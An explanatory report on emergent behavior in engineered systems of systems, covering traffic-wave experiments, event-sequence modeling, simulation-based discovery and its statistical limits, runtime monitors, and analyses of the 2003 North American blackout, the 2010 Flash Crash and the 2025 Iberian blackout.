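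Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment on a 260-meter ring with 21 or 22 cars. They wanted to know whether one car could remove the waves. Its speed could be under computer control, although a person always steered. They let a wave develop in each run and then changed how that one car drove:

- In experiment A, a program held a speed chosen by an observer and slowed down only when safety required it.
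- In experiment B, a trained driver did the same without the program.
- In experiment C, a program aimed for the car's own average speed over the past 38 seconds, so it needed no outside information.

| | Spread of speeds (standard deviation), m/s | Fuel, liters per 100 km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
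| C | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The table compares the period when the wave first ran freely with the best period of control, so it shows the method at its most successful. Experiment A gives the clearest evidence that the controlled car made the wave fade. The wave faded as the researchers raised the car's set speed to 7.5 meters per second, the average speed of the traffic. It returned when they tried 8.0, faded again at 7.5, and came back after they switched the program off.

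The model shows why one car can be enough to keep a wobble from growing. On a ring, a wobble eventually comes back to the driver who started it, so it grows only if the ratios of all the cars multiply to more than 1. If 20 drivers each add 5 percent, as in the motorway example, the product is 2.7. Adding one car that passes on less than 37 percent of the wobble brings the product below 1, and a car that holds a constant speed passes on almost nothing.

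Stern and colleagues told the other drivers to emphasize catching up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody else would smooth the waves. This probably also made waves more likely. They appeared after 79, 55 and 161 seconds in the three runs, compared with roughly 10 minutes in Japan. It is thus hard to predict when a jam will start, even on a track built to produce one.

### From the ring to the highway

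Real highways have several lanes, trucks, and drivers who cut in. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on Interstate 24 near Nashville, part of an experiment with 100 automated vehicles. A single car driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. The researchers measured the effect with a roadside system that tracked all the traffic.

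The savings on highways are smaller than on the ring. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, list one method that cut carbon dioxide by 35 percent in simulations based on highway data but by 12 to 16 percent in a field test. They note that the ring roads had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real highways. Using nine weeks of rush-hour data from Interstate 24, they calculated that smoothing could cut passenger cars' carbon dioxide emissions by 10 to 14 percent, depending on the lane, if no car falls more than 0.1 miles behind its actual position. Some methods need gaps of up to 0.2 miles, which tempt other drivers to cut in.

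Engineers call a line of traffic string stable if disturbances don't grow as they pass through it. They can design automated cars to meet this requirement, as *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does for a ring road. A cruise control that keeps a fixed time gap T between cars raises its desired speed by 1/T for each extra meter of spacing, so under the rule above it is stable only if T is more than 2/a. A one-second gap therefore needs a to be above 2 per second. Commercial systems may also react to the speed of the car ahead, which changes the condition, but engineers can derive the new one in the same way.

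*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which 25 people drove in single file along a straight highway in Hefei, China. Standard theory predicts that the drivers would amplify disturbances, but the disturbances died out. In a simulation of the same line of cars with commercial cruise control, small changes in the leader's speed grew into six bands of slow traffic.

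Zhou and colleagues think people damp disturbances because they don't follow one fixed rule. Above roughly 24 km/h, the longest gaps that drivers leave grow faster than their speed, and the extra room absorbs small changes. The model's single curve V(h) has no such variation. But the study compares real people with a simulated machine, uses settings from a single cruise-control system, and covers only one lane. The ring-road drivers were told to close gaps, so they may not have left the extra room, which could explain why waves formed there and not in Hefei. Testing this would require drivers to follow each set of instructions on the same road.

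Researchers are still working on the human part of the model. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician who worked on the Stern experiments, discusses phantom jams in idw's *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* (2026). His group is now using a driving simulator to study how people, automated cars and traffic flow affect one another.

### The label can go out of date

Phantom jams count as weak emergence on Maier's scale if they can be studied only by simulating every car. With the optimal-velocity model and measurements of V and a, an analyst can work out on paper whether steady traffic will break down, so that part of the behavior is simple emergence. The classification depends on the models available, even for the same drivers and road. An engineer who finds a behavior called "weak" in an old report should therefore check whether somebody has since found a reduced model.

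A search for a reduced model can fail because some processes may be irreducible, and a reduced model may answer only some of the questions about a system. For example, predicting the exact shape of a traffic jam still requires a simulation. A formula also gives a wrong answer if it uses the wrong V(h), the speed drivers aim for when the car ahead is a distance h away, even if the mathematics is correct.

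### Listing every sequence of events

Some emergent behavior, such as deadlock, depends on the order of events. Engineers can analyze a small model of it by listing every order the model allows.

Giammarco (2017), in *Verification and Validation of Behavior Models using Lightweight Formal Methods*, describes a student's model of drones that search for targets and track them. A much simplified version has four events. The drone finds a target, tracks it, reaches its fuel limit and turns for home. Suppose the designers write down only two rules: the drone must find a target before tracking it, and it turns for home only after reaching the fuel limit. Six orders are possible:

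1. Find, track, fuel limit, turn for home
2. Find, fuel limit, track, turn for home
3. Find, fuel limit, turn for home, track
4. Fuel limit, find, track, turn for home
5. Fuel limit, find, turn for home, track
6. Fuel limit, turn for home, find, track

In the last three, the drone goes after a new target when it should be saving fuel. Nobody designed this behavior, but neither rule forbids it. The student found the same flaw in the full model, where the drone might have to make an emergency landing or crash. One remedy Giammarco lists is to require drones to track only targets they found before reaching the fuel limit. In the simplified version, this removes orders 4 to 6 but leaves order 3, in which the drone turns for home and then starts tracking an old target, so the designers may need another rule.

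Monterey Phoenix, a modeling language and set of tools from the US Naval Postgraduate School, automates this kind of listing. The user describes the possible behavior of each system, person or part of the environment as a set of events, and specifies which events come before or contain others. The user writes interactions between the systems as constraints on the combined events. The tool then generates every sequence that the descriptions and constraints allow, up to a chosen scope, which is the maximum number of times a repeating event can repeat. In one of Giammarco's examples, this gives two sequences at scope 1, four at scope 2 and six at scope 3.

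Students have used it to find an order-processing system that waits forever after a customer cancels. In another model, a first responder gives an unconscious patient a medication that a bystander has already given. Both act sensibly, and the danger arises because the responder doesn't know about the first dose. The remedy was a wristband on which the bystander records the dose and time.

Giammarco labels the waiting order "simple" and the drone's late tracking "strong", following SEBoK's definitions, but the tool found both by the same method and would find them again in every run. Both would be simple on Maier's scale, because a model with a few events and no physics is enough to predict them.

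The list is guaranteed to include every sequence the model allows within the scope. If the model has no repeating events, the list is complete. Otherwise, a check at scope 3 doesn't cover a fourth repetition. The school relies here on the small scope hypothesis, that small examples can expose most errors, and reports that scopes of 1, 2 or 3 have exposed many serious ones. This is good evidence that small checks are worthwhile, but weaker evidence about how much they miss, because an error that needs 20 repetitions wouldn't be counted.

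Checking only small cases can miss phantom jams. Only waves that fit a whole number of times around a ring can persist there, so with N cars the limit on V′(h) rises from a/2 to a/(1 + cos(2π/N)). With the motorway numbers, the smallest unstable ring has six cars when they are 25 meters apart and 20 cars when they are 32 meters apart. Someone who checked every ring of up to ten cars at 32 meters would find no instability and might wrongly conclude that longer rings are stable too.

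The lists also grow quickly. Two systems that each go through four events in a fixed order can interleave them in 70 ways, three systems in 34,650, and four in about 63 million. Nobody can read that many sequences, so users write queries that search them for a particular combination of events. These queries find only the combinations somebody thought to search for. Users can also attach probabilities to events and calculate how likely a whole sequence is, but the result is only as accurate as those probabilities.

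The Naval Postgraduate School's *Monterey Phoenix Behavior Modeling* lists physics-based modeling and proving theorems among the things the tool does not do, so it couldn't derive the condition V′(h) > a/2, for instance. Its sequences also contain only events that someone put in the model. If the drone's designers leave out the loss of its radio link, no sequence will show what the drone does when the link fails, at any scope.

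## How well does simulation find behavior nobody was looking for?

Monterey Phoenix lists every possible sequence of events, but only of events somebody put into the model. An agent-based simulation is more likely to produce something new, because its parts follow their rules in situations that nobody described. The simulated birds of 1987 formed a flock although their rules didn't mention one, but somebody still had to notice it on the screen.

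### Reproducing a behavior and discovering one

Engineers who want to reproduce a past blackout know what to look for and can adjust the model until the blackout appears. But *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that different rules can produce similar outcomes, so reproducing a pattern doesn't show that the model has the right mechanism. In one classic simulation, residents with only mild preferences about their neighbors end up in segregated neighborhoods. A real city may have become segregated because of such preferences, or because landlords turned people away.

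Finding unexpected behavior is harder because the modeler has no particular behavior to look for. *Emergence Explained*, by Abbott, uses the Game of Life as an example. The program updates cells and contains nothing that represents a glider, so a person has to notice one crossing the grid. Abbott knew of no way to build a simulation that could identify such patterns by itself and work out how to exploit them. His other example is the September 11 attacks. A model of the airline system could include the fact that a fueled aircraft explodes when it crashes, but the model wouldn't give anyone the idea of using an airliner as a bomb. According to *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025), the modeling researcher Bankes also noted that there is no general algorithm for testing whether emergence has happened in a simulation.

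Language models can now do some of the searching. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents, uses a prompt that asks for emergent behaviors in the simulation's logs, three steps at a time, and defines those behaviors beforehand. It defines deception, for instance, as an agent intentionally communicating something that contradicts its own view of the situation. This helps researchers count deception in logs too long to read, but it isn't a search for behavior nobody has defined. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), which is about the security of groups of AI agents, suggests letting agents interact for a long time, logging everything and measuring whether new kinds of activity appear, though somebody then has to decide what counts as a new kind.

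### Subtracting what the parts do alone

Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, tried to flag candidates without describing them in advance. They extended a 2003 method by Kubik that compares what the agents do together with what they would do alone:

1. Run the simulation with all the agents and record each state of the system until one repeats. These states form the set L_whole.
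2. Run each agent alone from the same starting position and record its states.
3. Superpose these separate records in every combination, like transparencies laid on top of one another. The results form the set L_sum.
4. Remove from L_whole every state that is also in L_sum. The remaining states are the candidates, L_ξ.

In symbols, L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum. Szabo and Teo represent each agent as a formal grammar, a set of rules for rewriting strings of symbols. A state of the system is a string that the agents produce together.

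Suppose two birds fly towards each other along the same row of a grid. Each would keep to the row if it flew alone, but together they swerve. Any state with a bird outside the row is therefore a candidate for emergent behavior, because no combination of the solo flights contains it. If the birds had started too far apart to meet, there would be no candidates.

Szabo and Teo tested the method on a flock with equal numbers of ducks and geese on an 8-by-8 grid. Ducks could fly up to two cells per step and geese up to three. The birds avoided colliding with any neighbor, but they matched speed with and stayed close to only their own kind. In one run with ten birds, step 12 repeated the state at step 4, so the run contained 12 different states. All but the starting state were candidates. Szabo and Teo then defined a flock as at least five birds of one kind, each next to another of its kind, and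 10 of the 11 candidates contained one.

They ran each flock size ten times and averaged the results where they could:

| Birds | States reached together (L_whole) | Superposed states (L_sum) | Candidates (L_ξ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 12 |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 9 |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 23 |

The superposed set grows quickly because it contains combinations of the solo flights that would never occur together. A lone bird keeps its velocity on a grid whose edges join, so it returns to its starting point within eight steps. With up to eight positions each, four birds have up to 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations and ten have up to about a billion. The measured numbers are smaller, partly because some birds hover or return sooner, but the ten-bird case still took about an hour.

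Much of that hour may have been unnecessary. For each of the 26 states that the birds reached together, it should be enough to check whether every bird has a position and velocity that it, or another bird of its kind, would also have reached alone. Szabo and Teo used a different shortcut. They measured how far the birds had moved from their starting positions, left out the movement that each bird's solo flight would explain, and normalized the rest to a "degree of interaction" between 0 and 1. They counted a state as a candidate if its degree of interaction exceeded 0.1.

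With the shortcut, Szabo and Teo could simulate 1,024 birds on a grid of 128 by 128 cells in about nine hours. But it flagged 4,060 of the 4,072 states, so it hardly narrowed the search. The number of flagged states also depends heavily on the threshold. With 64 birds on a smaller grid, a threshold of 0.3 would flag 186 of 220 states, while a threshold of 0.4 would flag only three. Szabo and Teo acknowledge that the measure depends on which attributes one includes and leaves out agents that affect one another only indirectly.

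Either version flags states that differ from what the parts do alone, which describes almost every state of a system of systems. Two airlines exchanging a single message would be flagged, because neither can do that alone. An expert still has to decide which flagged states matter, as Szabo and Teo did when they defined a flock.

The method can also miss a behavior. Szabo and Teo suggest applying it to deadlock, but it could fail on the two seat-booking programs that each wait for the other's lock. Suppose a state records only which instruction each program has reached. When run alone, program A briefly holds the payment record while requesting the seat list, and program B briefly holds the seat list while requesting the payment record. Superposing these two states gives the deadlocked state, so the method would remove it from the candidates. The new behavior is that the programs never leave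 that state. To catch it, the designer would have to include "waiting" in the description of a state, and a designer who thought of that would already suspect the problem.

### A missile defense model

Diallo, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent behavior identification within an agent-based model of the Ballistic Missile Defense System*, looked for emergent behavior in a system of systems whose components are independently run and far apart. In their simulated game, a red side attacks and a blue side, the defense system, tries to stop it. They ran the game many times and analyzed the results with statistical debugging, a technique programmers use to locate faults by comparing runs that fail with runs that succeed and ranking conditions by how strongly they are associated with failure. A condition present in 60 percent of failures and 10 percent of successes is worth investigating, while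 one present in half of each is no help.

Diallo and colleagues found no strategy that guaranteed a win for the blue side, and more losing strategies than winning ones. Four strategies appeared in half the wins and half the losses. They called these four emergent because neither side can control them.

That is an odd use of the word. A strategy that is equally common among wins and losses doesn't help predict the winner, but neither does the color of the missiles, so this doesn't show that the outcome depends on how the components interact. The team had also defined winning and losing before the first run. They learned which strategies lead to either result, which is useful to a planner, but they weren't looking for a third kind of result.

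The finding that no strategy guarantees a blue win is solid as a statement about the model, since a single loss shows that a strategy doesn't guarantee a win. In a chapter of *Engineering Emergence*, Diallo and Lynch also report that at least one strategy guarantees a win for red, the attackers. That is much harder to establish by repeating the game, because a strategy that has won every time so far may lose the next time unless the model's rules make a loss impossible.

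### How much a clean record proves

If engineers simulate a system of systems 300 times and see no failure, they can conclude only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent per run. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If each run represents a day of operation, that rate would still mean three or four failures a year.

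The limit for other numbers of runs is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so the engineers would need about three million clean runs to lower it to one in a million. A behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 74 percent chance of not appearing in 300, so behavior that a simulation produces only occasionally, like some of Maier's strong emergence, is easy to miss. The calculation assumes that conditions occur as often in the simulation as in reality and that somebody would recognize a failure in the output.

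Simulation can also miss behavior that appears only in certain combinations of components. Twenty components have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets of all sizes. At one minute per run, engineers could try every pair in about three hours and every triple in 19 hours, but trying every subset would take two years. Giving each subset 300 runs would take about 600 years. Running all 20 together can miss a behavior even though it includes every subset, because one component may suppress what three others would show without it. In a system of systems, that component's owner may disconnect it for a day, and the behavior could then appear.

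Choosing the runs carefully helps with part of this. Suppose each of the 20 components has an old and a new version, and engineers want to test every pair of components in all four combinations of versions. The whole system can be configured in over a million ways, but eight runs are enough. In one run, every component uses its old version. Over the other seven, each component uses its new version in exactly four runs, and no two components have the same four. Any two sets of four runs out of seven overlap, so every pair runs new with new at least once. Because the sets differ, each pair also runs new with old both ways round. There are 35 ways to choose four runs out of seven, enough for all 20 components. The eight runs don't cover every combination of versions for three components, though, and a behavior that depends on timing may not appear even when the right versions run together.

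Engineers can also use earlier results to decide what to simulate next. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, tested self-driving cars this way, concentrating on situations where the car might perform badly. They found ten times as many problems as random sampling did. Their estimates of how often problems occur also had one-fifteenth the variance, so random sampling would need about 15 times as many runs to be as precise.

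*AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* (2024) describes a similar search through military simulations. It treats emergent behavior as rare, extreme events, and its search found one kind of them with about 3 percent of the computation that random sampling needed. This definition makes the search practical because a computer can look for unusually high or low values of a number, such as aircraft lost. But somebody has to choose that number, so the search can find an unexpected way to lose aircraft but will miss any harm that doesn't affect the chosen number. It will also miss harm that occurs in nearly every run, because that harm isn't rare.

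### What the model leaves out

All these methods search the model, and real systems can do things that the model can't. A simulation is built from the modelers' understanding of each constituent, which may be wrong in ways that matter only after the systems are joined. Kopetz and colleagues give the example of temperatures sent between American and European systems. A reading of 30 is just below freezing in Fahrenheit and a hot day in Celsius. A team that simulated both systems would probably use one unit for both, so the mismatch would appear only between the real ones. Kopetz and colleagues say that such mismatches have caused severe accidents.

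Modelers also have to stop at some level of detail. *Emergence Explained* describes a model that shows a communication line to be secure because its encryption is practically unbreakable. Somebody inside could still leak a secret without breaking the encryption, by timing messages to spell it out in Morse code. A model that leaves out the timing of messages can't show this leak.

Kopetz and colleagues call a flow of information a "hidden channel" if its sender doesn't know about it and the designers or modelers didn't capture it. Many hidden channels run through the physical environment. For instance, a smart card's processor gives off electromagnetic emissions that can reveal information to anyone who measures them.

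A hidden channel can also create a feedback loop. Suppose two owners cool neighboring buildings and both release the waste heat into a shared courtyard. When one system works harder, the courtyard warms, so the other system has to work harder and releases more heat. The systems exchange no messages, so a simulation of their data network would show two unconnected machines.

Even an accurate model goes out of date. *Complex Systems + Systems Engineering = Complex Systems Engineering*, also by Abbott, describes a system of systems as open to new applications at the top and to new versions of its basic components at the bottom, and as always slowly changing. If 20 owners each update their system twice a year, the whole changes every nine days or so on average. The 300 clean runs apply only to the combination of versions that the engineers simulated.

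People also change their behavior. Abbott observes that once a system exists, others may use it for purposes its builders never intended, as when accountants specialize in avoiding the effects of tax laws. Users also belong to larger organizations, which may press them to use the system in unexpected ways. Szabo and Teo, by contrast, assume that each agent's rules stay the same. Modelers can write agents that learn, but those agents can only discover what the model makes possible. Abbott notes that a model would need a great deal of plant biochemistry for a simulated plant to evolve bark as protection against insects. Likewise, an attacker in a missile defense game can't invent a tactic that depends on something the modelers left out.

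### Design rules, monitors and experience

Kopetz and colleagues propose several ways to deal with behavior that simulation has missed. During design, engineers should trace the planned flows of information between constituents, including those that pass through people or the physical environment. They should look for loops, and for places where one change could set off many others. They can insulate against any hidden channel they find, for example with a firewall or physical shielding. Messages should include what is needed to interpret their data, such as the units and the time of measurement, which would prevent the confusion over temperatures.

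Engineers could find the loop without simulation by tracing the flows in the courtyard, but only if they thought of air as a channel. They also can't trace what happens inside a constituent system whose owner doesn't disclose it.

During operation, engineers should record the actual flows using instruments that don't disturb what they measure. The timestamps should be precise because the order of events may decide the outcome. If two booking programs deadlock because they took their locks a millisecond apart, a log that records only whole seconds won't show which program took its lock first.

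For safety-critical systems, Kopetz and colleagues also recommend the independent monitor mentioned earlier. It should check the system's state and ignore the processes that produce it, which makes it much simpler than a monitor that follows those processes. A monitor for the booking system could raise an alarm whenever a booking takes longer than ten seconds. It would catch a deadlock that no test had revealed, even if its designer knew nothing about locks. This is the most direct answer to behavior nobody was looking for, because the monitor can detect a departure from the intended state even if nobody imagined the cause.

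Somebody must still specify the intended state, and the monitor will miss any harm the specification doesn't cover. The monitor will also raise false alarms. If it checks once a second and is wrong once in a million checks, it will raise one about every 12 days. Kopetz and colleagues want the alarm to trigger a return to normal operation or at least to a safe state. A booking system can stop and restart, but an air traffic system can't stop while aircraft are in flight. In a system of systems, the owners would also have to agree to share their data with the monitor and let it intervene.

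Adcock and colleagues put more weight on experience. They think simulating and revising one design gives engineers only limited hindsight, and they advise building several systems of the same type. Engineers can then compare the designs and share what worked as patterns and what failed as "antipatterns". The alarm network that collapses because senders keep repeating unacknowledged messages would be a good antipattern to list, since any engineer designing a new network can check for the same loop.

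An engineer can find a possible deadlock in a new type of system by comparing the order in which its processes acquire locks, so Adcock and colleagues go too far when they call it virtually impossible to predict such a system's emergent behavior. Their claim is better suited to behavior that depends on how people use the system. They also cite the engineer Sillitto, who observed that fields that successfully exploit emergence have good mathematical models and rigorously control how much their components vary, both in design and in operation. In a system of systems, each owner controls only the variation in their own part. Two cities may buy the same traffic control system and connect it to different buses, signals and emergency services, so one city's record of failures is only a partial guide for the other.

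## Which kinds of emergence were behind large documented failures?

Large failures are useful for testing claims that a behavior was unpredictable, because investigators can collect records and rerun models afterward. Three well-documented examples are the North American blackout of 2003, the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 and the Iberian blackout of 2025. In each case, much of the damage came from equipment or programs that belonged to many owners and worked roughly as those owners had set them. To classify these failures, we need to know whether the models available at the time could have reproduced them and whether anyone had run those models.

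### The blackout of August 14, 2003

Adcock and colleagues offer this blackout as an example of strong emergence, which in SEBoK's scheme means behavior that nobody expected. They write that the shutdown resulted from the design of the system, "even though there was no equipment failure". The final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) gives a different picture. Most of the early events involved FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio (times are Eastern Daylight Time):

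- **13:31.** A generating unit near Cleveland shuts down.
- **14:14.** The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room fails, and the operators don't notice.
- **15:05 to 15:41.** Three high-voltage lines that supply the Cleveland area touch overgrown trees and disconnect. They were carrying 44, 88 and 93 percent of their rated load.
- **From 15:39.** Smaller lines in the area overload and start to fail.
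- **16:05:57.** A fourth high-voltage line disconnects. Its protective relay has mistaken a heavy load at low voltage for a short circuit.
- **By 16:13.** More than 500 generating units have shut down, and about 50 million people have no power.

Equipment did fail, including a generator, an alarm system and three lines. The claim by Adcock and colleagues fits the last few minutes better. From 16:06 on, most lines and generators disconnected because their relays detected abnormal conditions and protected the equipment, as the owners intended. Each disconnection made conditions worse for the equipment still connected.

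When a line disconnects, its load immediately moves to the remaining lines. Suppose three identical lines run side by side, each at 60 percent of its rating. If one fails, the other two carry 90 percent each. If a second fails, the last one has to carry 180 percent. Utilities in 2003 had software that could do this calculation for a real network. The method, called contingency analysis, predicts the flows and voltages that would result from losing any single component.

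The Task Force's engineers ran such an analysis afterwards and found that at 15:05, just before the first line touched a tree, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible losses. They also estimated that disconnecting customers who were using 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout.

Nobody ran this analysis in time that day. The Task Force found that FirstEnergy did not routinely use contingency analysis and had not properly studied how vulnerable the Cleveland area was to low voltage. The regional coordinator, MISO, had an automatic tool, but it gave no usable results for much of the afternoon because its data omitted the outage of a line in a neighboring company's area. The tool was working properly again by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

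On Maier's scale, the overloading of the Ohio lines was therefore simple or weak emergence, since standard tools could calculate it. Contingency analysis could not have predicted that a line would fail at 44 percent of its rated load, because it assumes that a line can carry that load, but someone could have found this out by inspecting the trees. The spread of the blackout was harder to predict because it depended on the settings of thousands of relays and the order in which they acted. Even afterwards, investigators had trouble establishing that order because many of the recorders' clocks did not agree.

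SEBoK's label is still correct by its own definition, because the operators didn't expect the blackout. But the label doesn't mean they couldn't have seen the danger.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

US stock prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt. The main US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings in September 2010. Their account starts in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index (times are Eastern):

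- **14:32.** A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- **14:41 to 14:44.** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much, resell contracts they have just bought. The price falls about 3 percent.
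- **14:45:13 to 14:45:27.** These traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their combined holdings.
- **14:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stops E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price then starts to recover.
- **Until about 15:00.** Trading in many individual shares breaks down. More than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

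Kopetz and colleagues quote a report that some shares sold for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. They also quote a claim that the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. That figure is closer to how far the index was down for the day at its lowest point, and it had already lost more than 300 points before the sudden plunge.

In the regulators' account, the selling program and the fast traders formed a feedback loop. If the traders pass contracts back and forth so that volume rises from 20,000 to 60,000 a minute, the program's target rises from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute, as if the market could absorb more, although nobody new wants to buy. An engineer could have found this loop on paper by reading the program's rule and asking what else raises volume. On May 6 the sale took about 20 minutes. The regulators noted that the same company had earlier needed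 more than five hours to sell as many contracts with a method that also considered price and time.

Others have disputed how much the program mattered. The futures exchange pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of that day's E-Mini volume. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used account-level records and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and did not change their usual pattern of trading as prices fell. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, thought his orders were unlikely to be the cause and put more weight on the state of the market and the large sale.

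Kopetz and colleagues cite that last paper and consider the crash explainable in principle but still unexplained in practice, because nobody has a complete record of the order of events, and analysts can't inspect the trading programs or replicate what the human traders did. This seems right for the exact sequence, but too pessimistic about the mechanism. In most accounts, a large sale came when traders were nervous and few were willing to buy. The accounts differ on how much each element contributed. Settling that would require rerunning the afternoon without the sale, or without Sarao's orders, which is impossible without knowing the other traders' rules.

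Researchers could simulate markets in 2010, but they couldn't have used the real trading rules because the programs were secret. Some plausible rules would have produced a crash and others only a dip. That makes the Flash Crash the best candidate of the three for strong emergence in Maier's sense, where simulation doesn't reproduce the behavior reliably. A regulator with access to the programs might have been able to reproduce it reliably, which would make the emergence weak. The danger of a large order with no price limit in a thin market was foreseeable without simulation.

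Kopetz and colleagues believe that the kind of independent monitor they recommend could have prevented the crash by stopping trading within a fraction of a millisecond. The five-second pause is some evidence for this, because the safeguard, like such a monitor, did not use any information about the traders' strategies, and the E-Mini recovered after it. But the pause covered only the futures market, and shares traded on many other venues kept falling. The stock market's own circuit breakers did not stop trading either, because their lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which fell about 9 percent. A monitor for a system of systems has to cover all the constituents that can spread problems to one another, and its limits have to be tight enough to trigger in time.

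### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power, about 31,500 megawatts according to the trade publication Digital Substation. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concluded that the cause was excessively high voltage, which had never before blacked out the European grid.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Equipment lowers the voltage when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it produces reactive power. Transmission lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded. At the time, Spain required wind and solar plants to keep a fixed ratio between their reactive power and output. So when a solar plant that was absorbing reactive power reduced its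 output, it absorbed less, even if the voltage was already too high.

The following times come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a digest of the full report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power in the Iberian grid swings back and forth 0.63 times a second. |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing, 0.2 times a second, develops between Iberia and the rest of the continent. |
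| Before 12:32 | Operators damp the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. Voltage rises but stays within limits. |
| 12:32:00 onwards | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. Small ones reduce theirs, or disconnect, by 208 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW. |
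| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems cut off customers. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects. |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for its neighbors and brought them closer to their own disconnection limits. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavars of absorption. The Granada transformer was absorbing 165 megavars when it disconnected, so one protective relay raised the voltage more than the whole reduction had. Just before the rise, conventional plants in southern Spain were absorbing only 74 megavars, compared with 2,300 for wind and solar plants, so the south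 would lose most of its absorption if the wind and solar plants disconnected.

Two precautions made matters worse. The operators' actions stopped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Later, automatic systems cut off customers because the frequency was falling. That is the right response to a shortage of generation, but with less demand the lines carried even less power. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a lecture by a power engineer at Imperial College London, includes this among the reasons the voltage kept rising.

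An observer could also miss a problem by looking in the wrong place. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the grid operator saw 417.9 kilovolts on the transformer's 400-kilovolt side, which was within limits. But the relay measured the 220-kilovolt side, where the transformer's fixed setting made the voltage higher relative to its normal value, and that voltage was high enough to disconnect the plants.

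Portugal shows that the loop was not inevitable. According to Bialek, Portugal required wind and solar plants to help control voltage and had no voltage problems of its own. None of its plants disconnected before 12:33:18. Portugal lost power because its grid was connected to Spain's.

### Could anyone have simulated the Iberian blackout?

The voltage near Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute, but the panel's static models, which assume a steady state, reproduced only 3 to 4 kilovolts of that rise. One likely reason is that the panel had little information about small generators. Data from two manufacturers suggest that rooftop solar systems disconnected as the voltage rose, but grid operators could not monitor or control most of these systems.

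Simulations that track the voltage and the relays from moment to moment do better. Albustami and Taha took an artificial network with 2,000 connection points and applied three changes that had preceded the blackout in Spain (more lines in service, lower exports and less renewable output). In 57 simulations of this network and its variants, at most four plants disconnected and the region never separated from the rest of the grid.

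They then made ten more changes to make the model more like the Iberian grid, including adding plants that absorb reactive power at a fixed ratio, reducing the number of conventional generators and weakening the links to outside grids. Now a 708 MW fall in renewable output was enough to set off a series of disconnections. The first plant disconnected after 15 seconds, 14 more followed within two seconds, and the region separated four seconds after the first disconnection. As the model cut off customers, voltages rose and the remaining plants disconnected too. When the plants controlled voltage instead of keeping a fixed ratio, none of them disconnected.

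The runaway is weak emergence on Maier's scale, because a detailed simulation reproduces it and shows what prevents it. The loop is simple emergence, because one can work it out on paper from the fixed ratio and the relay settings. But the simulated network is artificial, and its voltage rose more slowly than Spain's. Albustami and Taha have not yet compared their method with measurements from a real grid.

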